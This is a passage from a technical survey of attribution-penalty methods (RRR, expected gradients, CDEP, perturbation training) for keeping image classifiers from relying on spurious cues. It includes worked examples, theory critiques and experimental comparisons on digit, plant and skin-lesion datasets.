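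RRR adds computation to training because the objective already contains a derivative. Gradient descent uses the derivative of R with respect to each weight, and R depends on how T changes with each pixel, so training requires a gradient of a gradient. This is easy to calculate for the cow score. If the penalty were the square of the grass pixel's gradient, it would be w₃² = 9, where w₃ is the grass weight. Its derivative with respect to w₃ is 2w₃ = 6, so one step of size 0.1 would reduce the weight from 3.0 to 2.4. In a deep network, the gradient at a pixel combines weights from many layers. If a pixel feeds a hidden unit with weight a, and the unit feeds the score with weight b, the gradient is ab while the unit is active. The derivatives of (ab)² are 2ab² with respect to a and 2a²b with respect to b. To calculate such terms automatically, the software runs the network forwards, works backwards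 from the output to the pixels while recording every operation, and then works backwards again through that record to the weights.

Rieger and colleagues object that this requires every part of the network to be twice differentiable. The usual hidden unit applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so it has no derivative at the bend. Ross and colleagues nevertheless trained ReLU networks this way, which works because the slopes on either side of the bend still depend on the weights. A more serious problem is saturation, where a pixel contributes to the score but its gradient is zero, like the grass pixel in the earlier example of a score that levels off. RRR does not penalise the network for using such a pixel.

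RRR can work with masks for only some of the training images. In one toy task, 50 masked images were enough to switch the network to a different rule, as long as every training batch included some of them. When no masks are available, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of networks. The first has no penalty. The second has a penalty wherever the first network's gradients were largest, the third wherever either of the first two had large gradients, and so on, until accuracy drops or the attributions stop changing. An expert then chooses among networks that are similarly accurate for different reasons. The procedure finds alternatives to a cue but does not show which of them involve shape.

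### Expected gradients

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) addresses saturation by building on integrated gradients. That method has two drawbacks for training. It typically takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image, and its results depend on the baseline image where its path starts. With a black baseline, for instance, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if it is part of a black cat.

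Their alternative, expected gradients, replaces the single baseline with the whole training set. Let x be the image, x′ a randomly chosen training image and α a random number between 0 and 1. The attribution of pixel i is the average, over all such choices, of

(x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at the blended image x′ + α(x − x′)

where f is the network's output.

For example, suppose the saturated grass pixel's contribution to the score rises with a slope of 3 up to a brightness of 0.3 and is flat above that. At its actual brightness of 0.5, the pixel contributes 0.9. If the reference image is black at that position, the blended brightness is 0.5α, which is below 0.3 when α is below 0.6. The calculation therefore gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in 60% of draws and zero in the rest, averaging 0.9. This equals the pixel's contribution, even though the ordinary gradient at a brightness of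 0.5 is zero.

Computing this average at every training step would be slow, so Erion and colleagues draw only one reference image and one α per training image. They argue that this is enough because the errors average out over many steps. They also save time by using other images in the same batch as references. However, the errors don't fully average out if the penalty squares the attributions. In the grass example, the square of the true attribution is 0.81, but the average of the squared draws is 0.6 × 2.25 = 1.35. The penalty then grows with the variability of the estimate as well as with the network's reliance on the pixel.

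Attributions for individual pixels also allow penalties that need neither masks nor target scores. One encodes the belief that neighbouring pixels should matter about equally. If φ_{i,j} is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, the smoothness penalty is

Σ |φ_{i+1,j} − φ_{i,j}| + |φ_{i,j+1} − φ_{i,j}|

The penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring attributions, so a row of 2, 2, 2, 0 has a penalty of 2, while 2, 0, 2, 0 has a penalty of 6. A network could lower the penalty by shrinking all its attributions towards zero, so Erion and colleagues first divide each map by its standard deviation. The penalty discourages scattered attributions, but a smooth map can cover a cow's hide or the field behind the cow as easily as the cow's outline.

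Another penalty from Erion and colleagues encourages sparsity, or reliance on few features. Training with it raises the Gini coefficient of the attributions, a statistic better known as a measure of income inequality. With four features, the coefficient is 0 if all have the same average attribution and 0.75 if one has all of it. Erion and colleagues applied this penalty to medical records, where each column has a fixed meaning such as age or blood pressure. It suits photographs less well, because the same pixel position can show a cow in one picture and grass in the next.

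### Contextual decomposition, layer by layer

Contextual decomposition (CD) scores a whole group of features at once. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) developed it for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and keep a memory of earlier words. In a review containing the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", CD was the only one of five methods that scored "favorite" itself as positive.

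CD divides every number inside the network into β (beta), the part due to the chosen group, and γ (gamma), which covers everything else, including interactions between the group and its surroundings. Most networks contain nonlinear functions, whose output does not divide neatly among their inputs, so Murdoch and colleagues average each input's contribution over the possible orders of adding the inputs. If two inputs of 1 enter the function tanh, the first contributes tanh(1) − tanh(0) = 0.76 and the second contributes tanh(2) − tanh(1) = 0.20, so each receives the average, 0.48.

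Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended CD to convolutional networks. Their first version, which stayed close to the original rules, performed poorly on deep ImageNet networks, so they changed how the method treats biases and ReLU. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. At the start, β holds the values of the chosen pixels with zeros elsewhere, and γ holds the remaining pixels. The two parts then pass through each layer as follows:

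- Linear and convolutional layers multiply their input by weights W and add a bias b. CD applies W to β and γ separately and shares out the bias in proportion to the absolute sizes of the results, so the group's share is b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|).
- For ReLU, the new β is ReLU(β), and the new γ is whatever remains of the real output, ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).
- Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small region. CD finds the position that wins in the real network, where β and γ are together, and passes on the β and γ from that position.
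- Dropout switches off random units during training, and CD applies it to both parts separately.

Suppose the group contributes 3 to a unit's weighted sum, the rest contributes −1, and the bias is 2. The group receives three quarters of the bias, so β = 4.5 and γ = −0.5. Their sum is 4, which equals 3 − 1 + 2. After ReLU, β is still 4.5 and γ is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. If max-pooling compares this unit with a neighbour whose total is 3, it passes on 4.5 and −0.5.

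The sum of β and γ equals the real output at every layer, including the class scores that the network converts to probabilities at the end. This does not guarantee that the output is divided correctly between them. For instance, the ReLU rule can give a β of 0 to a pixel that lowers a unit's output. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The first pixel reduces the output from 2 to 1. Its β is −1 before ReLU and 0 afterwards, so CD gives it no score at this unit, and the reduction is included in γ. A network could in principle use a distrusted pixel in this way without incurring a penalty.

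The parts can be frequency bands instead of pixels. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, put one band of an input into β and the rest into γ, then applied the same rules. They tested this on 500 simulated datasets in which one known frequency determined the label. CD's error rate in identifying that frequency was 0.4%, compared with 3.6% to 4.2% for three other attribution methods. The inputs were random numbers, so the test is better evidence that the arithmetic works than that the method works on photographs.

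### The CDEP loss and single pixels

CDEP puts CD scores into the general objective. For training image i, let p_i be the probability of the correct label, S a feature group, β_{i,S} the group's CD scores (one per class) and t_{i,S} the designer's targets. The loss is

Σ_i −log p_i + λ Σ_i Σ_S |β_{i,S} − t_{i,S}|

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. For a coloured patch in a skin photograph, S is the set of pixels in the patch and the target is zero. Rieger and colleagues also describe converting the CD scores to probabilities with a softmax function, a step that their formula omits. A softmax output is always above zero, so with that step a target of zero can only be approached.

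A mask cannot separate colour from shape in a coloured digit, because the same pixels carry both. Rieger and colleagues instead made each group a single pixel, with a target score of zero, so that the network would have to rely on combinations of pixels. Scoring every pixel in every image would have taken too long, so for each batch they sampled positions at random, favouring those where digits usually have ink. This also wastes fewer samples on pixels with the value zero, which start with β = 0 and keep a score of zero whatever the network has learned.

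The idea works only if a low single-pixel score indicates that the network uses combinations of pixels. Two small units provide a test. One computes the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each pixel contributes independently. The other computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If each pixel is either 0 or 1, this unit responds only when both are 1, so it detects a simple pattern.

With both pixels lit, the input is (1, 1) and both units output 1. For the averaging unit, the first pixel's CD score is 0.5. For the pattern unit, each pixel contributes 1 to the weighted sum, so each receives half of the bias of −1. β and γ are therefore both 0.5, and ReLU changes neither. The table also shows the results for the input (1, 0).

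| Input | Unit | Output | CD score of x₁ | CD score of both pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Average | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Pattern | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | Pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 1) the two units have identical scores because of how CD shares the bias, so the penalty does not push training towards the pattern unit. If the chosen pixel received the whole bias, its score in the pattern unit would be ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the penalty would favour that unit as intended. At (1, 0) the existing rule gives the units different scores, because only the averaging unit responds to the lone pixel. The single-pixel penalty is therefore a heuristic that can favour combinations on some inputs but not others.

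CDEP may still be better suited to this purpose than RRR. At (1, 1), the gradient with respect to x₁ is 0.5 for the averaging unit and 1 for the pattern unit. A penalty on squared gradients would therefore be 0.25 for the averaging unit and 1 for the pattern unit, four times as large. A calculation on two units can't establish how a whole network will behave, but this one is consistent with the coloured-digit results, where CDEP helped somewhat and RRR did not.

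Rieger and colleagues say that penalising attributions to isolated pixels stops a network from relying on local cues such as colour and texture, but the argument is much weaker for texture because texture, like shape, exists only in groups of pixels. A single brown pixel could come from fur, wood or soil, and fur is recognisable only by the arrangement of light and dark among neighbouring pixels. A network could therefore incur no single-pixel penalty and still recognise every animal by its coat. Penalising small patches instead would cover texture, but it would also penalise pieces of outline, such as the tip of an ear.

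### Computing costs

Rieger and colleagues measured the computing resources used in training on greyscale digits with a grey square in one corner, using a small convolutional network and batches of 64 images. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| RRR | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |

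CDEP took 3.6 times as long as ordinary training and used the most memory of the four. This is hard to reconcile with Rieger and colleagues' claim that it needs only a small, constant amount of extra memory, although they note that a constant overhead matters less as batches get larger. CDEP avoids the gradient of a gradient because it calculates its scores during the forward pass. But it has to carry two sets of numbers through every layer, and each further group needs another pass.

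The advantage appears when designers retrain only part of a network. For the skin photographs, Rieger and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network already trained on ImageNet and trained only the last few layers. The frozen layers always produce the same β and γ for a given image and patch, so the computer can calculate these once and store them. A gradient penalty can't reuse stored values so easily. The gradient at a pixel also depends on the later layers, which are still changing, so the computer has to work back through the frozen layers at each training step.

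Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of the skin experiment because, they said, it was too slow and needed too much memory. Erion and colleagues dispute this in a later supplement to their own paper. They trained every layer of VGG-16 on the same photographs and found that both expected gradients and RRR ran faster than CDEP and used less memory. CDEP could handle only four images at a time on their graphics card. They attribute CDEP's reported advantage to the frozen layers and stored scores in the original experiment, and suggest that Rieger and colleagues may also have drawn more reference images than necessary. Erion and colleagues have a rival method to defend, but the digit measurements also show no general advantage for CDEP. Singh and colleagues nonetheless repeat in their 2021 chapter that CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based methods.

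CD needs a separate pass for each group of pixels it scores, so CDEP is practical for one patch per photograph or a few sampled pixels. The smoothness penalty needs a score for every pixel, which would take 50,176 CD passes for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas expected gradients produces all the scores together.

CD also needs a rule for each type of layer. In the instructions for CDEP's code, *deep explanation penalization*, the developers say that it does not work for every kind of network and that users may have to write their own function. Erion and colleagues add that CD may be difficult or impossible to apply to networks built on attention, which vision transformers use to combine information from different patches. Gradient penalties work with any network that standard software can differentiate.

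### Penalising Grad-CAM maps

The general objective works with any differentiable attribution, including Grad-CAM's coarse heat maps. The designer shrinks the mask to the size of the heat map and adds up the heat in the irrelevant cells. This takes relatively little computation because it goes back only to the last convolutional layer. In networks such as ResNet-50, which average each final feature map and then apply one linear layer, the gradients that Grad-CAM needs are fixed multiples of that layer's weights, so training requires no gradient of a gradient.

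Grad-CAM is convenient but imprecise. On a 14 by 14 map of a 224 by 224 image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels and also draws on information from the area around them, so a penalty just outside a cow can also affect how the network uses the cow's outline. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so a background that lowers a class's score incurs no penalty on that class's map. Such a penalty can make a network rely less on the field behind a cow, but it is too coarse to distinguish the cow's edge from the hide beside it.

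### Networks built for cheap attribution

Another way to reduce the cost is to change the network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the bias from every layer. In a network made of linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling, this means that multiplying the image by a positive number multiplies every class score by the same number:

F(αx) = αF(x)

Integrated gradients with a black baseline follow the path from black to the image, which consists of the dimmed images αx. Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to pixel i shows that the gradient is the same at every point on this path except the black image itself. Averaging along the path is then unnecessary, and the attribution is simply

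x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

One gradient calculation gives the exact result. Penalising that result still requires a second derivative, but no longer requires dozens of gradients per image.

Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the share of images for which the correct label was among the network's top five guesses fell from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50 and from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG-16. A network without biases can still detect combinations of pixels. For example, if pixels x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1, x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 1 only when both are 1.

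Hesse and colleagues also tested the claim that one reference image is enough for expected gradients. They used the sparsity penalty on medical survey data, training on 200 random samples of 100 people each. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match the accuracy of their bias-free network, and did slightly better with more. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training with 32 references took about 130 times as long as training with their method. However, their method brings back the black-baseline problem, because any pixel with the value zero has an attribution of zero.

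Boehle's doctoral thesis takes the redesign further with two architectures, CoDA and B-cos networks. A single linear transformation can faithfully summarise what such a network computes for a given image, and training aligns that transformation with the features relevant to the task. The attribution is therefore part of the network's design, but it is still only a score for each location.

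## What mathematical analysis says a penalty can guarantee

An input-gradient penalty measures only how the output responds to tiny pixel changes at the training images. Designers usually want the output to stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes by any amount, in any image. Because the penalty is local, a classifier can reduce it to zero and still fail this global requirement.

### Flat at every training point

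Suppose each image has just two features: a relevant one, x₁, and an irrelevant one, x₂, such as the brightness of a planted patch. In a plot with x₁ running across and x₂ running upwards, a classifier that ignores x₂ has a vertical boundary between its classes. Let x₂ be 0, 1 or 2 in every training image, and let the score be

f = x₁ + x₂ − sin(2πx₂)/(2π)

The derivative of the score with respect to x₂ is 1 − cos(2πx₂), which is zero whenever x₂ is a whole number, as it is at every training point. A gradient penalty on x₂ is therefore zero for the whole training set. The boundary is vertical at the height of each training point but curves sideways between those heights. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 still raises the score by 1, as it would if the score were x₁ + x₂. Expected gradients would detect this particular curve because the method also takes gradients at blends of two training images.

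An ordinary network can produce such a curve with two ReLU units. The function 5·ReLU(x₂ − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x₂ − 0.6) is flat at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and rises from 0 to 1 between x₂ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6.

Smoothness limits how much the output can change between training points. Suppose two training points differ only in x₂, by a distance h, and the slope in x₂ is zero at both. If the slope can change by at most M per unit of x₂, it can reach at most Mh/2 halfway between them, and the output can change by at most Mh²/4. With h = 1, that limit is 1 for M = 4 and 0.1 for M = 0.4. The usual way to make a network smoother is weight decay, the penalty on large weights that RRR also includes, but it weakens the response to relevant features too.

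*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) showed the effect with a small network trained on two-dimensional points. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical at each training point but curved overall. Strong weight decay straightened it.

Gradient descent may well find curves like these, because a spurious cue is often the easiest way to lower the loss. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse one case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input agrees with the label in nearly every example. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns the third input first, which suppresses learning of the real rule. As the total number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label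 and to 0% where it disagrees, even when there is about enough data to learn the real rule if the cue were absent. The proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero. It includes no attribution penalty, so it shows what a penalty has to overcome but not whether one would succeed.

### Training against perturbations

Heo and colleagues propose changing the irrelevant pixels during training and requiring the correct label anyway. If the mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, the loss for one image x is

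loss(x) + α × (largest loss at x + ε·m)

where each entry of ε can be anything from −κ to κ, and α sets the weight of the second term. Finding the largest loss exactly is impractical, so they try three approximations. The simplest adds random noise to the irrelevant pixels and averages the loss. The second searches for a harmful change, using seven gradient steps that raise the loss.

The third method, interval bound propagation, tracks a range of pixel values through the network. If a unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, its output lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Repeating this at each layer gives a range for every class score, and training uses the lowest score for the correct class and the highest score for each of the others. The ranges are guaranteed to contain the true values but become too wide to be useful in large networks. Heo and colleagues recommend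 the method only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

### What the two theorems establish

Heo and colleagues' main theorems concern Gaussian process regression, which predicts a number instead of a class and starts from a probability distribution over possible functions. The theorems cover a case with two inputs, the second of which is irrelevant. A length scale sets how far an input must move before the output changes much. Let s be the average of 1/(length scale)² under the distribution they assume for length scales. An s of 1 corresponds to a length scale of about 1, and an s of 0.01 corresponds to a length scale of about 10, which makes the functions much smoother.

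Theorem 1 assumes that a gradient penalty has succeeded completely, so that the derivative with respect to x₂ is exactly zero at every training point. It states that if x₂ then increases by δ, the output rises by at least

2δs × (a term of order x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

Heo and colleagues conclude that the output can be insensitive to x₂ only if s is very small, but that also makes the function smooth in x₁. Giving each input its own length scale would avoid this, though a deep network has no such setting for each pixel.

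Theorem 1 can't be true for every dataset, because if all the training targets are zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere and never changes. The phrase "of order" leaves out factors that depend on the training data and can be zero or negative. The proof also averages over length scales while treating a matrix that depends on them as fixed. The theorem is safer to read as a heuristic argument for smoothing. The sine example shows more simply and soundly that zero gradients at the training points are not enough.

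Theorem 2 concerns training against perturbations, and gives an upper limit:

|change in output| ≤ 2 × C × s × δ_max × f_max

Here f_max is the largest output and δ_max is the largest distance, along x₂, from any input to the nearest training point. An input is covered if its loss is below a small threshold. C, the largest distance along x₂ from any input to a covered one, measures how well the training worked. If s, δ_max and f_max are all 1, reducing C from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the limit from 1 to 0.1, so better coverage tightens the limit without extra smoothing.

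But the theorem doesn't show that perturbation training achieves a small C. It also leaves out the small output differences that the loss threshold allows, so the limit is slightly too low when C is close to zero.

Heo and colleagues analyse a two-layer ReLU network whose gradients on the irrelevant features are zero at every training image. They conclude that the change in output grows with the size of the perturbation and with the squared size of the weights, but their derivation supports this only as an upper limit, and it drops a constant term. It shows at most that small weights help, not that a gradient penalty must fail without them. Neither theorem covers deep convolutional networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

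### When much of the image is irrelevant

Perturbation training has a weakness of its own, which Heo and colleagues illustrate with a linear model that predicts a number y from D + 1 features. The first D features are irrelevant but equal y exactly in the training data. The last is relevant but noisy, with a noise variance of 1/K. Training adds random noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best prediction weights each feature by the inverse of its noise variance, so the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(D + K) and each irrelevant one gets 1/(D + K). With K = 10, the weights are:

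| Irrelevant features (D) | Weight on the relevant feature | Total weight on the irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The noise fails because the model can average it away. The average of 100 irrelevant features has a noise variance of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the relevant feature. Stronger noise would help, but its strength has practical limits. The strongest noise Heo and colleagues tried had a standard deviation of 2, which would raise the relevant weight for D = 100 only to 0.29.

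The same calculation applies to a squared gradient penalty. Adding noise with variance σ² to the irrelevant inputs of a linear model raises the expected error by σ² times the sum of their squared weights. Because the gradient of a linear model is its weights, this is the same as a gradient penalty with λ = σ². *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) cites an older result by Chris Bishop that extends this equivalence to other models under certain conditions. The penalty's advantage is that the designer can make λ as large as they like. With λ = 1,000, the relevant weight for D = 100 is 0.99.

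Searching for the worst perturbation should avoid the averaging problem, because the search can push all the irrelevant features in the same direction. Heo and colleagues argue that this approach still falls short in practice, because the worst perturbation is hard to find when thousands of pixels can change.

### Four datasets

The researchers tested these ideas on four datasets. Their version of Decoy-MNIST places each handwritten digit beside an equally large coloured block, with the digit randomly on the left or right. The block's colour reveals the label in training, but matches a different digit in the test images. The plant task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, and ordinary networks partly rely on the nutrient solution behind the leaf. For testing, the researchers replaced this background with its average colour. The skin-lesion images, some of which contain coloured patches,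 are the ones Rieger and colleagues used. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The worst group is the class with the lowest accuracy or, for skin lesions, the lowest-accuracy group of three: cancers, benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one.

| Training | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Plants, worst group | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
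| No penalty | 15.1 | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 72.5 | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

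The digit results fit the analysis well. Half of each image is irrelevant and every pixel in that half reveals the label, so random noise does little. Gradients on the training images also suggest why the combination works. The gradient penalty weakened the network's response to both the coloured block and the digit. It made the block's gradients tiny (a median of 0.0023), but they were still about a quarter as large as the digit's. With interval bounds, the block's gradients were much larger, at 6.7, but only a twentieth as large as the digit's.

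The exact figure for the gradient penalty is less certain. An appendix lists its best average accuracy on the digits as 64.1%, with between 39% and 50% for other values of λ. Adding the gradient penalty to the worst-case search brought no gain on the plants, although their background is also large, so the number of irrelevant pixels can't be the whole explanation.

The skin results involve a trade-off that the worst-group figures don't show. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 56% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 80% to 63%. CDEP had a similar effect. A likely reason is that no cancer in the data has a patch, so the absence of a patch is evidence of cancer, and a network that ignores patches loses that evidence. Perturbation training didn't remove the dependence on patches either. When the researchers painted over the patches on benign lesions,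 accuracy on those images fell from 99% to 62% after training with the worst-case search, and from 99% to 82% after training with interval bounds. Both results varied widely between runs.

The fourth dataset was about 600 photographs from six classes of Salient-ImageNet, which has masks for the relevant and irrelevant parts of ImageNet photographs. The network was a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. The measure was relative core sensitivity, which compares accuracy when noise covers the irrelevant region with accuracy when it covers the object. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 100. The score rose from 47.9 without a penalty to 52.5 with the gradient penalty, 58.7 with the worst-case search and 65.0 with both. Yet with noise on the irrelevant region, the gradient-penalised network classified only 82.2% of the photographs correctly, compared with 87.5% for the ordinary network.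 The noise reduced its accuracy less, but its accuracy without noise was also lower.

### Why CDEP did badly

CDEP scored no better than ordinary training on the digits and plants, although Rieger and colleagues had reported favourable results for it. Heo and colleagues point to differences in the data and the networks. In the earlier digit task, the planted cue took up much less of the image, and every method did about equally well. For skin lesions, Rieger and colleagues used a pretrained VGG network and different measures of accuracy, whereas Heo and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch, with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

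Heo and colleagues also tried several strengths of weight decay for the gradient penalty but not for CDEP, although their theory implies that smoothing is crucial. On the plants, CDEP's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs, so its average there means little. Adding CDEP to the worst-case search did help, raising average digit accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8%. The results are good evidence that CDEP is unreliable without pretraining and careful tuning, but weak evidence that CD scores are worse than gradients in general.

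### Guarantees around an image and on new images

Penalising gradients throughout a region is a more direct way to close the gap. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) penalise the largest gradient on the irrelevant pixels anywhere within a chosen distance of the training image, when only those pixels change. They conclude that if this gradient never exceeds δ within a distance ε, the output changes by at most δε(1 + ε/2). Their proof wrongly assumes that a small gradient implies a small second derivative, but the result still holds because elementary calculus gives the tighter limit δε. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 2, the output can change by at most 0.2.

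The guarantee requires a true upper limit on the gradient. Interval bounds provide one, but random sampling and search do not. Compared with RRR, the interval version raised worst-group accuracy from 85% to 95% on an easier digit task with a small corner patch, from 65% to 82% on the plant dataset, and from 63% to 72% on the skin-lesion dataset.

Ghitu and colleagues also argue that the protection from perturbation training weakens with the square root of the number of irrelevant features. In a linear model, this square-root factor arises only because their proof bounds each weight separately. A limit on the worst combined perturbation bounds all the weights together, without that factor.

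Their most useful finding may be that, on the digits, the accuracy of earlier methods, including RRR, hardly changed when the researchers removed masks from the training set but dropped when they changed the weight decay. The smoothing from weight decay may have contributed more to accuracy than the masks did. Crediting a mask-based penalty with an improvement therefore requires a comparison with weight decay alone.

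A different kind of guarantee concerns new images. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, show that if a model satisfies a constraint on its attributions at k randomly chosen images, its average violation on new images from the same source is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

2R + √(ln(4/δ)/(2k))

for violations measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With k = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.05. R measures how flexible the violation scores are across the models considered, and for large networks it can be too large for the limit to mean anything.

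Even a perfect guarantee of this kind covers only images from the same source as the training images. If x₂ is always a whole number in that source, the sine function satisfies the gradient constraint at every image but still uses x₂. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that constraints can reduce the number of labelled images needed, by ruling out many possible models. That benefit, too, is limited to images from the same source, where the spurious cue still predicts the label.

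The penalty can also smooth the model by itself. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies a gradient penalty on the whole image, without a mask, as a defence against small triggers that an attacker plants in mislabelled training images. In kernel regression, the penalty acts like a longer length scale, mainly suppressing components of the function that vary rapidly as the image changes. This rate of variation is unrelated to spatial frequency within an image. The penalty weakens the triggers but also reduces the model's ability to fit the data. In Granziol's experiments with deep networks on small photographs, stronger penalties always lowered accuracy on clean test images.

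### Shape and texture inside the mask

All these results concern features that a mask marks as irrelevant. In the four datasets of Heo and colleagues, those features are coloured blocks, patches and backgrounds. Such masks don't distinguish an object's shape from its texture. If one classifier recognises cows by the folds and contours inside their outline, another recognises them by the texture of their hide, and neither responds to the background, the gradient penalty is zero for both, whatever the value of λ. Perturbing the background doesn't distinguish them either, since neither output changes. Which one training produces depends on the ordinary loss and on which cue the network learns more easily. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on others, and a network that can no longer use grass to recognise cows may use the texture of their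 hide instead.

A classifier that was completely insensitive to the background could not even use an object's outer outline. If a cow-shaped and a horse-shaped region are cut from the same large sheet of brown hide and placed on different backgrounds, changing only the background pixels can turn either picture into the full sheet. A classifier whose output never changes with the background must therefore give both pictures the same score as the sheet. It could still use contours inside the animal, such as the eye or the fold of a leg, but not the silhouette, because an outline is visible only where the object contrasts with its surroundings. Real penalties fall short of complete insensitivity, so a network may still be able to use the outline, but less so the closer the penalty comes to its global goal.

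## Experiments with digits and planted colour, patch and texture cues

A network can satisfy an attribution penalty and still use the feature that the penalty targets, so researchers have to test its predictions to see whether its use of the feature has changed. This is hard to measure on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows how much a correct "cow" prediction depended on the grass. Experimenters therefore plant their own cues, usually in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The planted cue reveals the label in the training images. Experimenters then break that link in the test images and use the drop in accuracy to measure how much the network relies on the cue.

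The meaning of a test score depends on how the test set breaks the link between the planted cue and the digit's class. If the cue in each test image matches a wrong class, a network that uses only the cue scores about 0%. If the cue is random, the same network scores about 10%, because there are ten digits. A network that uses only the digit's shape should score about 99% in either case.

### Coloured digits

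Rieger and colleagues gave each digit class its own colour in training and inverted the colours for testing, so that a red digit would become cyan. They trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and for CDEP they penalised the scores of single pixels. The table shows their test accuracy in per cent, averaged over thirty runs, and the results of an easier task that used grey patches.

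| | No penalty | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Corner patches | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

On the coloured digits, expected gradients reached 10.0% accuracy only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave every image the same answer, which is right one time in ten. Rieger and colleagues also tried a variant recommended by the developers of expected gradients, which penalises differences between the attributions of the three colour channels, but it never beat chance either.

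CDEP was the only method that improved accuracy, and accuracy rose as Rieger and colleagues strengthened the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the gain. But the network still got more than two thirds of the digits wrong. Rieger and colleagues point out that reducing the images to one colour channel would easily solve the task. They kept the colour to measure how much a penalty can reduce a network's reliance on it.

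A calculation for one pixel suggests why RRR did nothing. A pure red pixel has channel values (1, 0, 0). A unit with weights (1, 0, 0) detects redness, while a unit with weights (1, 1, 1) detects ink of any colour, which is more useful for recognising shapes. Both units output 1 for this pixel. The sum of squared gradients is 1 for the redness unit and 3 for the ink unit, so a gradient penalty favours the unit that uses colour. The pixel's CD score is 1 for both units, so CDEP favours neither. This can only be part of the explanation, since a real network combines many such units over several layers.

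*Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) tested a CDEP network on further versions of the digits. The network scored 23.4% with inverted colours and 37.4% with random ones. It was still using colour, since a network that ignored colour would have scored the same on both. When every pixel had its own random colour, so that no single colour could suggest a class, the network scored 33.1%. Either it had learned the shapes poorly or the speckled digits were too unfamiliar. The paper also lists 31.0% for CDEP on inverted colours, which is probably copied from the original result. The 23.4% looks like a separate run, so the original result may be somewhat optimistic.

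Their own method penalises a direction inside the network instead of pixels. Colour and shape share the same pixels, but they can lie along different directions in a later layer. They find the direction in the last convolutional layer that best separates images of plain colour patches from images of random shapes. The penalty grows when the gradient of a loss lines up with that direction. The method scored 27.0% when the biased network supplied the direction, since a network trained on zeros that are always red tends to confuse "red" with "red zero". It scored 41.8% when a large pretrained network supplied the direction, and 50.9% with an added pixel-level penalty from RRR.

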